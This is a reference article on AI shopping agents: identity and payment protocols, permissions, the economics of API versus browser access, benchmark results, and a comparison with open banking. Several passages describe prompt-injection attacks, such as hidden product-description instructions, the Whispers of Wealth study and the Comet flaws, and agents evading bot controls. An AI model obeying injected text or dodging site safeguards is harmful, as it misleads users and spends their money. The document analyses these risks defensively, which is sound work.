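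Later work has mostly accepted the aim and questioned whether existing login systems can achieve it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025, with South as lead editor. It finds that current standards work reasonably well when one agent uses tools within a single organization, but less well when an agent passes part of a task to another company's agent or keeps working long after the user has gone. It also warns that people who face too many permission requests will stop reading them.

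In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built agents that each hold their own identity and credentials and show them to other agents without a central login provider. The prototype worked, but it had problems when the language model alone handled the security steps. Ordinary software should do these checks, as it should for robots.txt.

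All of these systems depend on platforms that want to use them. A pharmacy can verify every token and still refuse the agent.

### Shopping and payment protocols

MCP doesn't define what a cart, a delivery slot or a refund is, so without a further standard, a developer has to learn how each shop defines them. Several groups of companies have written such standards, partly to save developers this work and partly to influence how agents buy things.

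OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the **Agentic Commerce Protocol** (ACP) in September 2025, together with Instant Checkout. The protocol defines how an agent opens, updates and completes a checkout with a merchant. To pay, the agent passes on a token that works only for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. A thief who stole the token for an $80 grocery order could not use it at an electronics shop.

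Google introduced the **Universal Commerce Protocol** (UCP) in January 2026. Biometric Update's *With Gemini integration Walmart joins effort to infuse AI* reports that Google developed it with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, and that it covers the entire purchase process and works with MCP. A shop publishes a file listing the functions it supports, such as checkout or order tracking, so an agent can check them before it starts. Customers can link their accounts through OAuth.

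The **Agent Payments Protocol** (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, is meant to give shops proof of what a customer authorized, in case she later denies ordering something her agent bought. In AP2's first version, the customer signs a "mandate" with a cryptographic key. If she is present for the purchase, she signs the exact cart and its price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs her conditions in advance, such as a coffee machine for at most $150 before Friday. If the agent then buys a $210 machine, anyone with a copy of the mandate can see that it exceeded her limit.

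The card networks also have schemes for identifying agents. Visa's **Trusted Agent Protocol**, developed with Cloudflare, builds on Web Bot Auth. Visa-approved agents sign their requests, and the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. A shop could then let an agent read prices freely but check it more strictly at checkout. **Mastercard Agent Pay** replaces the card number with a token linked to a particular agent, so the customer's bank can recognize that agent's payments and apply the customer's limits to them.

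| Scheme | Who started it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | A common checkout, and payment tokens for one merchant and amount |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers | A common format from search to order tracking |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, with payment companies | Signed evidence of what the customer authorized |
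| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | Signed visits from agents that Visa has approved |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Card tokens linked to one agent |

The schemes overlap, but a single purchase can use several of them. An agent might identify itself with Visa's signature, fill a cart through UCP and prove the customer's consent with an AP2 mandate.

The companies behind these schemes publish the specifications of ACP, UCP and AP2 for anyone to use. That gives them less control than a private API would, but they still strongly influence what each standard includes. A retailer that helped write UCP had good reason to ensure that it would remain the seller and keep the customer relationship. The card networks also decide which agents qualify as trusted. A shop that relies on Visa's judgment no longer has to examine every developer, but a developer that Visa rejects may be shut out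 of many shops at once.

Adoption is easier to measure by counting partners than purchases. Shopify has probably gone furthest in making its merchants available to agents. Its *Agentic commerce has arrived* invites developers to connect through MCP, search hundreds of millions of products, put items from any of its merchants into one cart, and start a checkout. But very few of those merchants were selling through AI tools in March 2026. ACP lost its main showcase, Instant Checkout, that same month, and OpenAI then extended the protocol to help merchants supply product information to ChatGPT. Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the end of 2025, but enabling a card doesn't show that anyone has used it to pay through an agent.

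Many of the large companies support more than one scheme. Walmart and Etsy, for example, have each worked with both OpenAI and Google. A retailer that does this avoids depending on one AI company, so a long list of partners is weak evidence that a standard will last.

### Permissions that don't fit the task

One weakness of limited credentials is that a platform defines their scopes in advance for all its customers, so they aren't tailored to each errand. A permission to place grocery orders up to $80 lets the woman's agent buy her rice and milk, but it would also let the agent buy $80 worth of wine.

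A supermarket could let a customer set separate permissions for her agent, covering alcohol, substitutions, new brands and delivery times. But if 15 shops each asked her 12 such questions, she would have to make 180 decisions, and she would probably press "Allow" every time. A better design might start with a narrow permission and ask for more only when a task requires it. For example, it could ask about alcohol when she wants the agent to buy wine.

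If the channel has no permission for refunds, she has to request a refund herself or give a browser agent access to her whole account.

### Agents misled within their permissions

An attacker doesn't need to break a credential if he can trick the agent into misusing it. Suppose a coffee seller hides a line in its product description that tells AI agents to prefer this brand for family orders, and the woman's agent buys four packs at $19 each. Every check succeeds because the signature is valid, she did connect the agent, and $76 is below her limit, but she has still been cheated. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a program that could be tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

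*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) demonstrated such attacks on a shopping agent that used AP2 and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simple malicious prompts changed how the agent ranked products and got it to reveal sensitive data. Newer models may resist these prompts better. A signed mandate wouldn't stop the attack on the ranking, because it proves only that the customer approved a purchase, and she may have approved it because of what the agent told her.

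Spending limits are still useful here because they cap the damage whether or not anyone detects the attack. Requiring the customer to approve each purchase helps if she reads the request carefully. She would surely notice a television in her grocery order, but she might not notice an unfamiliar brand of coffee.

### Who holds the log

Separate purchase records make it easier to see what an agent bought, but they help less with finding out why. If Muse orders twelve cartons of milk instead of two, the woman can see her order and her conversation with Muse, but not the requests Muse sent or the list of products Walmart returned. Each company can blame the other, and she would need records from both to find out which is right.

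Signed records could help if the customer gets a copy. A signed mandate for two cartons would show that the mistake came after her approval. A signed copy of the product list would also let an outside researcher check whether Walmart ranked its most profitable milk first. Retailers have little reason to offer that, since the ranking is a valuable secret. A platform that designs its own channel also decides what goes into the log.

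### Identification as a tool for exclusion

Sunil reports Amazon's complaint that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. If Muse signed its requests, Amazon would know which visits came from Meta and could block them all with one rule, instead of relying on detectors that sometimes block human customers. The same signature that lets Walmart give Muse a profile would therefore make Amazon's block easier to enforce and more accurate.

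A platform could also discriminate in less obvious ways, such as sending signed requests from a rival's agent to slower servers, showing that agent fewer discounts, or charging its developer more. Once every request identifies the agent that sent it, the platform could do all of this with existing technology.

One possible response is for an independent organization to check agents and issue anonymous credentials, which prove that a visitor is an approved agent without revealing which one. Cloudflare has worked on anonymous credentials that also limit how many requests each holder can make. The supermarket could then admit approved agents, enforce the woman's spending limit and stop any one agent from flooding its servers, but it couldn't single out Meta's agent.

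Anonymity makes it harder to hold a developer responsible. If an approved agent started placing wrong orders, the supermarket would have to ask the issuer to identify it and withdraw its credential. The agent would also be hard to keep anonymous once the woman had linked it to her account by name, so anonymous credentials suit price comparison better than buying.

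## How platform choices push agents toward official channels or human-like browsing

A platform decides which methods of access to offer, but the agent's developer usually decides which one the agent uses. A customer ordering groceries may not care whether her agent sends requests to the supermarket's API or clicks through its website as a human shopper would. The developer cares because the two methods differ in how often they work and how much they cost.

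### A rule for choosing the channel

The choice comes down to a short rule, which is this reference's own illustration, with invented amounts. The developer should use the official agent channel if:

v·q₁ − p ≥ v·q₂ − k

Here *v* is what a completed task is worth to the developer, *q₁* is the success rate of the official channel, *q₂* is the success rate of the browser, and *p* is the platform's fee per attempt. The extra cost of using the browser, including computing and any trouble with blocks, is *k*.

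Suppose a completed grocery order is worth $2, the official channel succeeds 95% of the time, the browser succeeds 75% of the time, and *k* is $0.25. The official channel is worth $1.90 per attempt before the fee, and the browser is worth $1.25 after subtracting *k*. The developer will therefore pay up to $0.65 per attempt to use the official channel. If the supermarket's blocking cuts the browser's success rate to 30%, the browser is worth only $0.35, and the developer will pay up to $1.55.

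highest fee = v·(q₁ − q₂) + k, as long as browsing still pays

The supermarket can thus more than double its fee without improving its channel, by making its website harder for agents to use. Zhang and Xu reach a similar conclusion in a formal model of bargaining. If the platform can veto automated access, the user and the developer have worse alternatives if talks fail, so they get a worse deal. This is hold-up, in which one party can demand better terms because another has already made an investment that is worth little without the first party's cooperation. A developer who expects hold-up will spend less on adapting its agent to that platform.

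The table applies the rule to several policies the supermarket might choose.

| Supermarket's policy | Official channel | Browser | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little blocking, $0.50 fee | $1.40 | $1.25 | Official channel |
| Little blocking, $1.00 fee | $0.90 | $1.25 | Browser |
| Strong blocking, $1.00 fee | $0.90 | $0.35 | Official channel |
| Strong blocking, $1.70 fee | $0.20 | $0.35 | Browser |
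| Strong blocking, no channel | None | $0.35 | Browser |
| Browser succeeds 10% of the time, no channel | None | −$0.05 | Neither |

Without an official channel, browsing pays when *q₂* exceeds *k/v*, or 12.5% in this example. A supermarket that only blocks would have to stop about seven attempts in eight before the developer gave up. For a task worth $20, such as getting concert tickets, browsing would pay at any success rate above 1.25%. For a price check worth 10 cents, it wouldn't pay at all. Blocking therefore discourages low-value visits first, although the platform may worry more about high-value ones.

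A platform can also raise *k*. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, threatened to ban users who tried OpenClaw-style automated access. Under such a ban, the user loses an account but the developer loses no money, so a developer may give it too little weight.

The rule leaves out the one-time cost of connecting to a channel. A connection that costs $20,000 to build and saves 40 cents per task pays for itself after 50,000 tasks. A large supermarket might get that many orders in a month, but a neighborhood pharmacy never will. Marro and colleagues argue that the work of setting up keys and logins often pushes legitimate projects into workarounds such as screen scraping.

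### Web pages, MCP and APIs on the same tasks

The success rates in the rule are invented, but several experiments have compared real ones. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four mock electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest white Xbox or buying a graphics card. The agents reached the shops by four routes:

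- **Web pages:** The agent clicked links and filled in forms, reading each page's underlying structure rather than screenshots.
- **MCP:** Each shop offered functions for search, cart and checkout, with its own names and formats.
- **NLWeb:** Each shop answered questions in ordinary language, and all of them used the same format for product data.
- **A search index:** The agent searched copies of the shops' pages that a crawler had collected earlier, and used separate functions to buy.

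The table averages the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Route | Tasks completed | Model cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 57% | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Search index | 68% | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

Compared with web pages, MCP improved cost and time much more than success rates. Based on these averages, using MCP for a $2 task would be worth paying a fee of about 35 cents, including 25 cents saved on computing costs.

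The averages also hide some large differences. With GPT-5, the agent completed 93% of the cart and checkout tasks through MCP and 67% through web pages. But on vague requests, such as finding a compact keyboard for working away from home, it completed 60% through web pages and only 47% through MCP. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed every checkout task through web pages, which was better than it did with the newer GPT-5 by any route. That category had only 15 tasks, so a few chance failures could change the ranking.

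In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with newer models. They set 729 tasks in three business programs: ServiceNow (requests to IT departments), GitLab (software projects) and ERPNext (orders and accounts). One agent used a browser, another wrote its own requests to the programs' APIs, and a third used popular open-source MCP servers. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average model cost per task.

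| Model | Browser | Direct API requests | Ready-made MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

The MCP tools did badly because they left out much of what the tasks required, not because of the MCP protocol. The agent completed at most 18.5% of the tasks on ServiceNow, where it had 83 narrow tools, but more than half on ERPNext, where it had seven general ones. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the narrow tools with one general tool that could send any API request, nearly the whole gap disappeared.

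For a shopping platform, this means a badly designed channel may not be worth using even if it is free. With GPT-5.4 and tasks worth $2, the highest fee under the rule is 24 cents for direct API access and minus 49 cents for the MCP tools, so a platform with tools like these would have to pay the developer to use them.

The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three programs, and they conclude that companies should build on APIs. But they based two of the three task sets on tests designed for browser agents, so the tasks don't obviously favor that conclusion. Applying the results to shops is a larger problem, because business customers pay for broad APIs, while a shop may offer outsiders only search and checkout.

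Missing functions were also the main problem in an experiment with desktop programs. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set 440 tasks in 18 programs, such as a photo editor and a spreadsheet. The best agent working through the screen completed 59.1%, and the best agent using text commands completed 48.2%. After the researchers added the missing commands, the text-command agent completed 69.3%. They knew the criteria for the final checks when they added the commands, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect.

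*The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that adding tools to browser agents generally raised their token use on a set of test websites, especially when the agents had a very large library of API functions to search. If a supermarket offered an official channel with 300 functions, agents might use more tokens choosing between them than they save by not clicking.

### How far better models have narrowed the gap

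Better models have nearly closed the gap in success rates between browsing and other routes, at least on sites that don't block agents. In the mock shops, browsing trailed the other routes by 5 to 11 percentage points with the 2025 models. For three of the four early 2026 models that Bechard and colleagues tested, the success rates of browsing and direct API requests were within about a percentage point of each other.

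More recent evidence points the same way. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) compared Gemini Flash models that worked through a screen with ones that used text commands offering the same functions. Their scores were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and the screen-based models scored higher on two. The tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and marking objects in images and videos, so the results are only indirect evidence about shopping. The three studies also used different tasks, so they don't form a trend.

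The gap in cost has lasted longer. On ServiceNow, using the browser cost two to seven times as much per task as direct API requests, because the model had to read a large page at every step. The difference in dollars is smaller with cheaper models. Across all three programs, the API saved an average of $2.75 per task with Opus 4.6 and 24 cents with GPT-5.4.

As browser agents improve, a platform that doesn't block them has to lower the most it charges for its official channel. If the browser in the first example succeeded 95% of the time, as often as the official channel, the highest fee would fall from $0.65 to $0.25. Blocking that cut the browser's success rate to 30% would still raise the highest fee to $1.55. A platform that wants to charge for access therefore has more reason to block browser agents as they improve. But the same improvements help agents pass CAPTCHAs, so the platform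 would have to rely more on behavioral detection, logins and the threat of closing accounts.

An agent can also switch between routes during a task. On ServiceNow, an agent using Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks only through direct API requests and 51 only through the browser. Always picking the better route would have raised its success rate from about 73% to 89%. When given access to both routes, the agent did no better than with one on Sonnet 4.6, but reached 83% on Opus 4.6. With Sonnet, it took 82% of its actions through the browser, despite instructions to prefer API requests for handling data.

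In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents working on a programming task used only their assigned MCP tools in 6 of 21 runs. Developers who promise a platform that their agent will use the official channel should therefore enforce this in software.

### Which agents say what they are

An official channel normally requires an agent to identify itself, while on the open website its developers can choose whether it does. The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues is the broadest record of these choices. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents, selected from 95 candidates. The final set includes 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 agents that automate work for businesses. The index records 45 fields for each agent, based on public documents, websites and demos.

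Few of the 30 agents had published details that a website could use to verify them. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or other parties by default that they were dealing with AI. For 16, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent reaches websites. The makers of Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, advertised its ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human."

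The index describes the market at the end of 2025, before Google named Google-Agent or Meta released Muse. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had documented and did not test the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even though their developers have not said so publicly. They gave the developers four weeks to make corrections, but only 23% replied.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced how AI chatbots collect web pages by putting unique markers on the researchers' own websites and looking for them in the chatbots' answers. Microsoft's Copilot and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai used pages fetched by programs with published names. The chatbot Solar got its pages from visitors that looked like Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. Baidu's ERNIE used both its named crawler and a visitor that looked like Chrome, so a company with a well-known crawler may also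 collect pages in ways a website can't recognize.

Google's Gemini used pages fetched by Googlebot, which also collects pages for Google Search. Most shops would lose too much by blocking Googlebot. A developer risks little by identifying its bot if websites need the bot's visits, but websites don't yet need visits from a new shopping agent, so identifying itself could get it blocked.

### The penalty for declaring

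Since identified agents are easier to block, their developers need to know how often websites refuse them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* tested this with a simple page fetcher and an automated browser. Both named their operator and never tried to get around a block. Three of the four large merchants it studied in detail refused both programs access to the pages with their offers.

The study also tested the home pages of 555 merchants, and neither program could read 105 of them, or 19%. The unreadable share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers, and 43% for the 35 travel sites. Most sites let a program that identified itself read at least the home page, but retail and travel sites, where shoppers' agents have the most to do, were among the least open. The programs' operator was a small AI company that few site owners would recognize, so sites might admit a well-known agent more often.

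Suppose a browser agent succeeds 75% of the time when it doesn't identify itself, and 29% of shops would refuse it if it did. Identifying itself would lower its success rate to about 53%, which would cost the developer about 44 cents per attempt, using the earlier amounts. This assumes that the agent can enter those shops when it doesn't identify itself, which the study's figures don't establish. The assumption is plausible for many sites, though, because six of the seven browser agents that Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free bot controls.

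If Muse identifies itself and Amazon blocks it, while an undeclared agent fills the same customer's cart, other developers will learn not to declare their agents. Platforms will then see mostly undeclared agents, which look suspicious, and will have more reason to block any they detect.

Platforms could change this by offering identified agents benefits such as fewer CAPTCHAs or higher request limits. In the example, lower browsing costs alone wouldn't be enough, because even cutting *k* from 25 cents to zero would save less than the 44 cents the developer loses. The platform would also have to let more identified agents in. Pattison and colleagues want agents to state their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms to state how they treat agents. A developer could then find out before a visit whether the platform would refuse its agent for identifying itself.

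### Evidence of what the agent saw

If a purchase through ordinary web pages goes wrong, the only record of the terms the agent saw may be its own.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* gives the example of an agent that must book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page lists a nightly rate and states that it includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't mention tax. If the agent books and the bill exceeds the budget, the customer will want to know what the page showed. The developer may have a screenshot, but the resort could question it because the developer has a stake in the dispute.

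In an assessment of 330 online merchants, only 18 published enough information in their terms to work out the full price. An agent might learn the total by filling a cart and going to checkout. An official channel could provide the total earlier, with a signature showing that the shop made the offer.

Browser records have the advantage that they can capture details a supermarket could leave out of its official channel's log. For example, a screenshot of search results can show which rice the supermarket put first and which brands carried a "Sponsored" label.

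### Recovering from mistakes

Agents that use text commands and agents that use the screen fail for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed tasks from the best agent of each kind. For the text-command agent, 94% of failures came from missing functions or functions that didn't work as documented. For the screen agent, 61% came from mistakes in a sequence of steps, such as skipping a confirmation, and the rest from not finding the right control.

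Agents have trouble working around missing functions. When Bechard and colleagues asked agents to order an iPad Pro in ServiceNow, the agent with MCP tools found it in the catalog but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead. The browser agent got lost on a complicated page. The agent that wrote its own API requests made formatting errors and tried wrong addresses, but it used the error messages to correct these mistakes and completed the order. Its attempt cost about a tenth as much as the browser agent's.

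APIs have the advantage of clear error messages, but they can also report success when nothing has happened. On tasks where an administrator had to act as another user, ServiceNow's API returned a success code, but the change never took effect because it depended on browser cookies. The direct API agent failed all of these tasks, while a browser agent needed two clicks.

For a shop, the most expensive mistake may be a repeated order. Suppose the connection drops just after the woman's agent orders her groceries. A browser agent has to check the order history to see whether the order went through. If it presses the button again without checking, she may get everything twice. A well-designed official channel can give each order its own number and ignore a second request with the same number, so the agent can safely try again.

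### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI reads, like the coffee seller's hidden line in a product description. An API can return the same description, so both routes are exposed. But a web page usually adds reviews, advertisements and pop-ups, where an attacker can also hide instructions. A misled browser agent can also do more. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests attacks on agents, the browser agent on a mock shopping site has 27 tools, including some for managing saved passwords and credit cards. An agent with a credential for grocery orders doesn't have such tools.

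Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt-injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents in their index, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious page as commands, and that attackers could use special links to extract data from services the user had connected. Only 7 of the index's 30 agents had documented defenses against prompt injection.

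These counts don't measure how often attacks succeed, and there is little public evidence of success rates against current shopping agents. The 86% success rate for deceptive pop-ups comes from tests on older agents without good defenses, so it would be a poor estimate for current agents.

Even without a good estimate of the attack rate, we can compare the possible losses. Suppose one shopping trip in 10,000 ends in a successful attack, whichever route the agent takes. The expected loss per trip is less than a cent if a credential limits the loss to $80, but 20 cents if a browser agent could spend $2,000 from the saved card. A developer that had to compensate its users would add that difference to *k* and pay more for the official channel. If its users bear the loss, it has less reason to choose the safer route.

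### Where browsing is better

Browsing works on far more websites than official channels do. Steiner and colleagues point out that it requires no work from the shop, while MCP and NLWeb need the shop to build something. The woman's agent can use a small bakery's website even if the site doesn't support MCP. Browsing also covers more of what each site can do. For example, Bechard and colleagues note that ServiceNow's public API can't replace its drag-and-drop editor for building automated workflows.

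Some shopping tasks also depend on how things look. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), 15 of the 45 tasks require visual information, such as choosing the more brightly colored of several products. An API that returns only names and prices would not help an agent make that choice.

A browser can also give the user more control. The woman can watch her agent fill the cart, see the same prices it does, and take over if it picks the wrong milk. But this depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found that 5 of the 30 agents had a mode for watching important actions live, while Comet and Browser Use gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started.

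An agent can combine the safety of an official channel with the reach of a browser. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agents use structured requests where these are good enough, fall back on the screen where they aren't, and apply the same rules and keep the same records on both routes. For the grocery order, the agent's own software should enforce the $80 limit even when the supermarket's channel already does, so that the limit still applies if the agent has to finish the order on the website.

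The browser also protects developers against changes in an official channel. A platform can raise its API prices at short notice, as Reddit did, but it can't easily take down the pages that its human customers use. The option to browse benefits a developer even if its agent never opens the website. In the first example, the supermarket can charge at most $0.65 because the agent could browse instead. If browsing were impossible, the supermarket could charge up to $1.90, the full value of the channel to the developer.

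## Bank data: an earlier shift from shared passwords to limited access

Banks once faced much the same choice about financial apps that shops now face about AI agents. For years, these apps logged in with customers' passwords and read the web pages banks had made for people. Many now use APIs and limited credentials, but the shift has taken more than twenty years and is still incomplete in the US.

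### Screen scraping

Suppose the woman who buys her groceries by agent also wants a budgeting app to track what she spends on them. The older way to connect it to her bank is screen scraping:

1. She types her online banking username and password into the app.
2. A program logs in to the bank's website as her.
3. It opens her account pages and copies the balance and transactions.
4. The company behind the program keeps her password and repeats the visit, often several times a day.

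Most apps leave this work to a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid or Yodlee that connects apps with many banks. The bank receives a correct password, just as a shop receives a valid login when a browser agent works in a customer's account. The app only needs to read the customer's transactions, but the password may also let it send money. ABA Banking Journal points out that a customer who shares her login can't limit what the other company sees.

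A customer may not realize that she has shared her password. PNC, a large US bank, sued Plaid in 2020, alleging that Plaid had copied the look of PNC's login screen and misled customers into handing over their passwords. The two companies settled with a data-sharing deal in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025).

Banks sometimes blocked aggregators, as in late 2015, when several large US banks, including JPMorgan, temporarily restricted their access. But banks mostly put up with screen scraping, because a customer whose budgeting app stopped working might well blame her bank, and few banks could offer the app a better way to get her data.

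### Why banks came to prefer APIs

An API let banks address the security problem without cutting off the apps. An app with an OAuth token can read balances and transactions but can't send money. A thief who breaks into the aggregator gets tokens, which the bank can cancel, rather than customers' passwords.

Banks also wanted to settle who pays when something goes wrong. If a thief empties an account with a password stolen from an aggregator, the customer will ask her bank for the money. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote in his 2024 letter to shareholders that third parties should be liable for the risks they create. A bank can put that liability into its contract with a company that uses its API, along with an insurance requirement and a right to inspect the company's records, but it has no contract with an unknown program that logs in as a customer.

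Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) reports that JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests from third parties in June 2025, or about 730 per second. Customers had initiated only 13% of them. The rest reportedly helped developers improve their products or prevent fraud, so some may also have benefited customers. An employee complained in a memo that the requests were "massively taxing our systems," but the number of requests alone doesn't show how much they cost the bank.

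Once aggregators moved to APIs, banks could count each company's requests and charge for them. Whether banks are allowed to charge depends on the country.

### Open banking in the EU and the UK

Since January 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has required banks to let licensed companies read payment accounts and start payments if the customer consents. Banks can't charge for this or insist on a contract first. Detailed technical rules have applied since September 2019.

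Under the technical rules, a bank can build a separate interface (an API) for these companies or let them use the same pages as its customers. Either way, the company must identify itself to the bank. If the API breaks down, the company can generally use the customer pages instead, unless a regulator has exempted the bank from providing this backup. A program can therefore use pages made for people without pretending to be a person. The backup gives banks a reason to keep their APIs working, since companies can return to the customer pages when an API fails.

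The rules also cover load and liability. When the customer isn't present, an app can fetch data at most four times a day unless the bank agrees to more. If someone makes an unauthorized payment through an app, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the app's company if that company was at fault. The customer doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the app's company made the mistake, whereas the woman would have to work out who was at fault if her shopping agent ordered twelve cartons of milk.

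The UK adopted the same directive, and its competition regulator also ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build APIs to a common standard and to pay for the body that developed it. Developers of a budgeting app could therefore reuse most of their work from one bank to the next. Elsewhere in Europe, banks followed several standards, and the quality of their interfaces varied more.

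Some of the safeguards were a nuisance. Customers originally had to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many connections lapsed. Since 2022, UK customers have been able to renew their consent in the app instead.

UK customers can also give an app limited permission to move money. With a variable recurring payment, the customer sets a maximum per payment and per period, and the app can then make payments within those limits without asking each time. The competition regulator required the nine providers to offer this free for transfers between a customer's own accounts. An AI agent that moved spare cash into savings would need much the same permission.

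### The negotiated route in the US

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which was responsible for the detailed rule, didn't finish it until October 2024. In the meantime, banks and aggregators negotiated their own agreements.

| | EU and UK | US |
|---|---|---|
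| Who can connect | Any licensed company, if the customer consents | Companies with an agreement, often through an aggregator, or those that use customers' passwords |
| Price of basic access | Free | Negotiated, and often free until 2025 |
| What the app can do | Read payment accounts and start payments | Mostly read; other rules cover payments made with the data |
| Liability | Set largely by law | Set partly by contract |

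Negotiation lets a bank and an aggregator agree on details that a law might get wrong, but it favors companies that are large enough to bargain. According to PaymentsJournal, 11 banks and other financial institutions also partly own one aggregator, Akoya, and PNC and Wells Fargo have steered their clients toward it.

### How far the shift has gone

Open Banking Limited, which runs the UK standard, counted more than 15 million users in July 2025, though someone who connects accounts at two banks may be counted twice. Apps made 67 million API requests in 2018 and nearly 6 billion in 2020, and by mid-2025 customers were making about 30 million payments a month through open banking. The large banks' APIs have lately been available more than 99% of the time on average, but an API can count as available without returning everything the app needs.

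The CFPB estimated in 2023 that at least 100 million Americans had authorized a third-party app to access their account data. That is a larger share of adults than in the UK, even though US banks had no enforceable duty to build APIs. People evidently wanted these apps with or without a mandate, so the UK's rules probably affected how apps connect to banks more than whether people use them.

The CFPB also estimated that screen scraping fell from about 80% of US apps' attempts to access data in 2019 to about 50% in 2022, while APIs that don't need the customer's password rose from less than 1% to 24%. Most of the remaining attempts used APIs that still required the password. Such APIs can carry the same risk as screen scraping.

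More recent figures are harder to compare. The Financial Data Exchange, an industry group that maintains a common API standard, counted 114 million customer connections in 2025, but one person can have several. Screen scraping with customers' credentials is still prevalent, according to *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) on Consumer Finance Monitor, the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* identifies technical barriers and a lack of common standards as obstacles to wider use of open banking in the US.

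### JPMorgan's fees

In July 2025, JPMorgan sent price lists to aggregators, which until then had typically received the data for free. The fees would have cost aggregators and their clients hundreds of millions of dollars. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out* estimates up to $300 million a year for Plaid alone. Plaid made 57% of the requests in June, or about 13 billion a year at that rate, so $300 million would have been roughly 2.3 cents per request. That is nearly a hundred times what Reddit began charging apps in 2023, although a bank has more reason to spend money on securing each request.

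JPMorgan's stated reason for the fees was the cost of building a secure system. But Bloomberg Government reports that the bank wanted to charge payment companies more than others, and that its fees could in some cases have exceeded a company's revenue from a transaction by as much as 1,000%. Reading a balance presumably costs the bank the same whichever company requests it. Payments carry more risk of fraud, which could justify some of the difference, but payment apps also compete with JPMorgan's own business. Steve Boms, who heads a trade group for financial data companies, called the fees an "arbitrary and punitive tax" on competitors.

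The aggregators were in a weak bargaining position because they had built their businesses on free access, and an app can't easily tell its users to leave the largest bank in the country. Returning to passwords would have made connections slower and less reliable. In September 2025, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan an undisclosed amount. By November, the bank had paid agreements with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which together handled more than 95% of third-party requests, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025). *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (Biswas, 2025) reports that the bank accepted less than it had first proposed and made concessions on how it handles requests. A spokesperson for the bank said that the free market had worked.

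### The section 1033 rule in late 2026

The CFPB's 2024 rule would have prohibited most of these fees. Banks sued to stop it. Under President Trump, the agency first asked the court to strike down the rule, then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that it probably exceeded the agency's authority.

The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. It had not published the text, but Consumer Finance Monitor had reported in June that the agency planned to let banks charge fees after answering a certain number of requests for free. The proposal was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit (2026), a company that sells data services to banks. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect a lawsuit whatever the rule contains,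 from either banks or financial apps depending on the fees.

A free allowance could discourage waste without charging for ordinary use. Suppose the woman's budgeting app fetches her data 30 times a month, but only four of those times are because she opened it. If the first ten requests each month were free and each additional one cost two cents, the app would pay 40 cents a month, or nothing if it fetched data only when she opened it. An AI agent that checked her balance every hour would make 720 requests a month and pay $14.20. The agent would pay much less if the bank notified it when her balance ran low.

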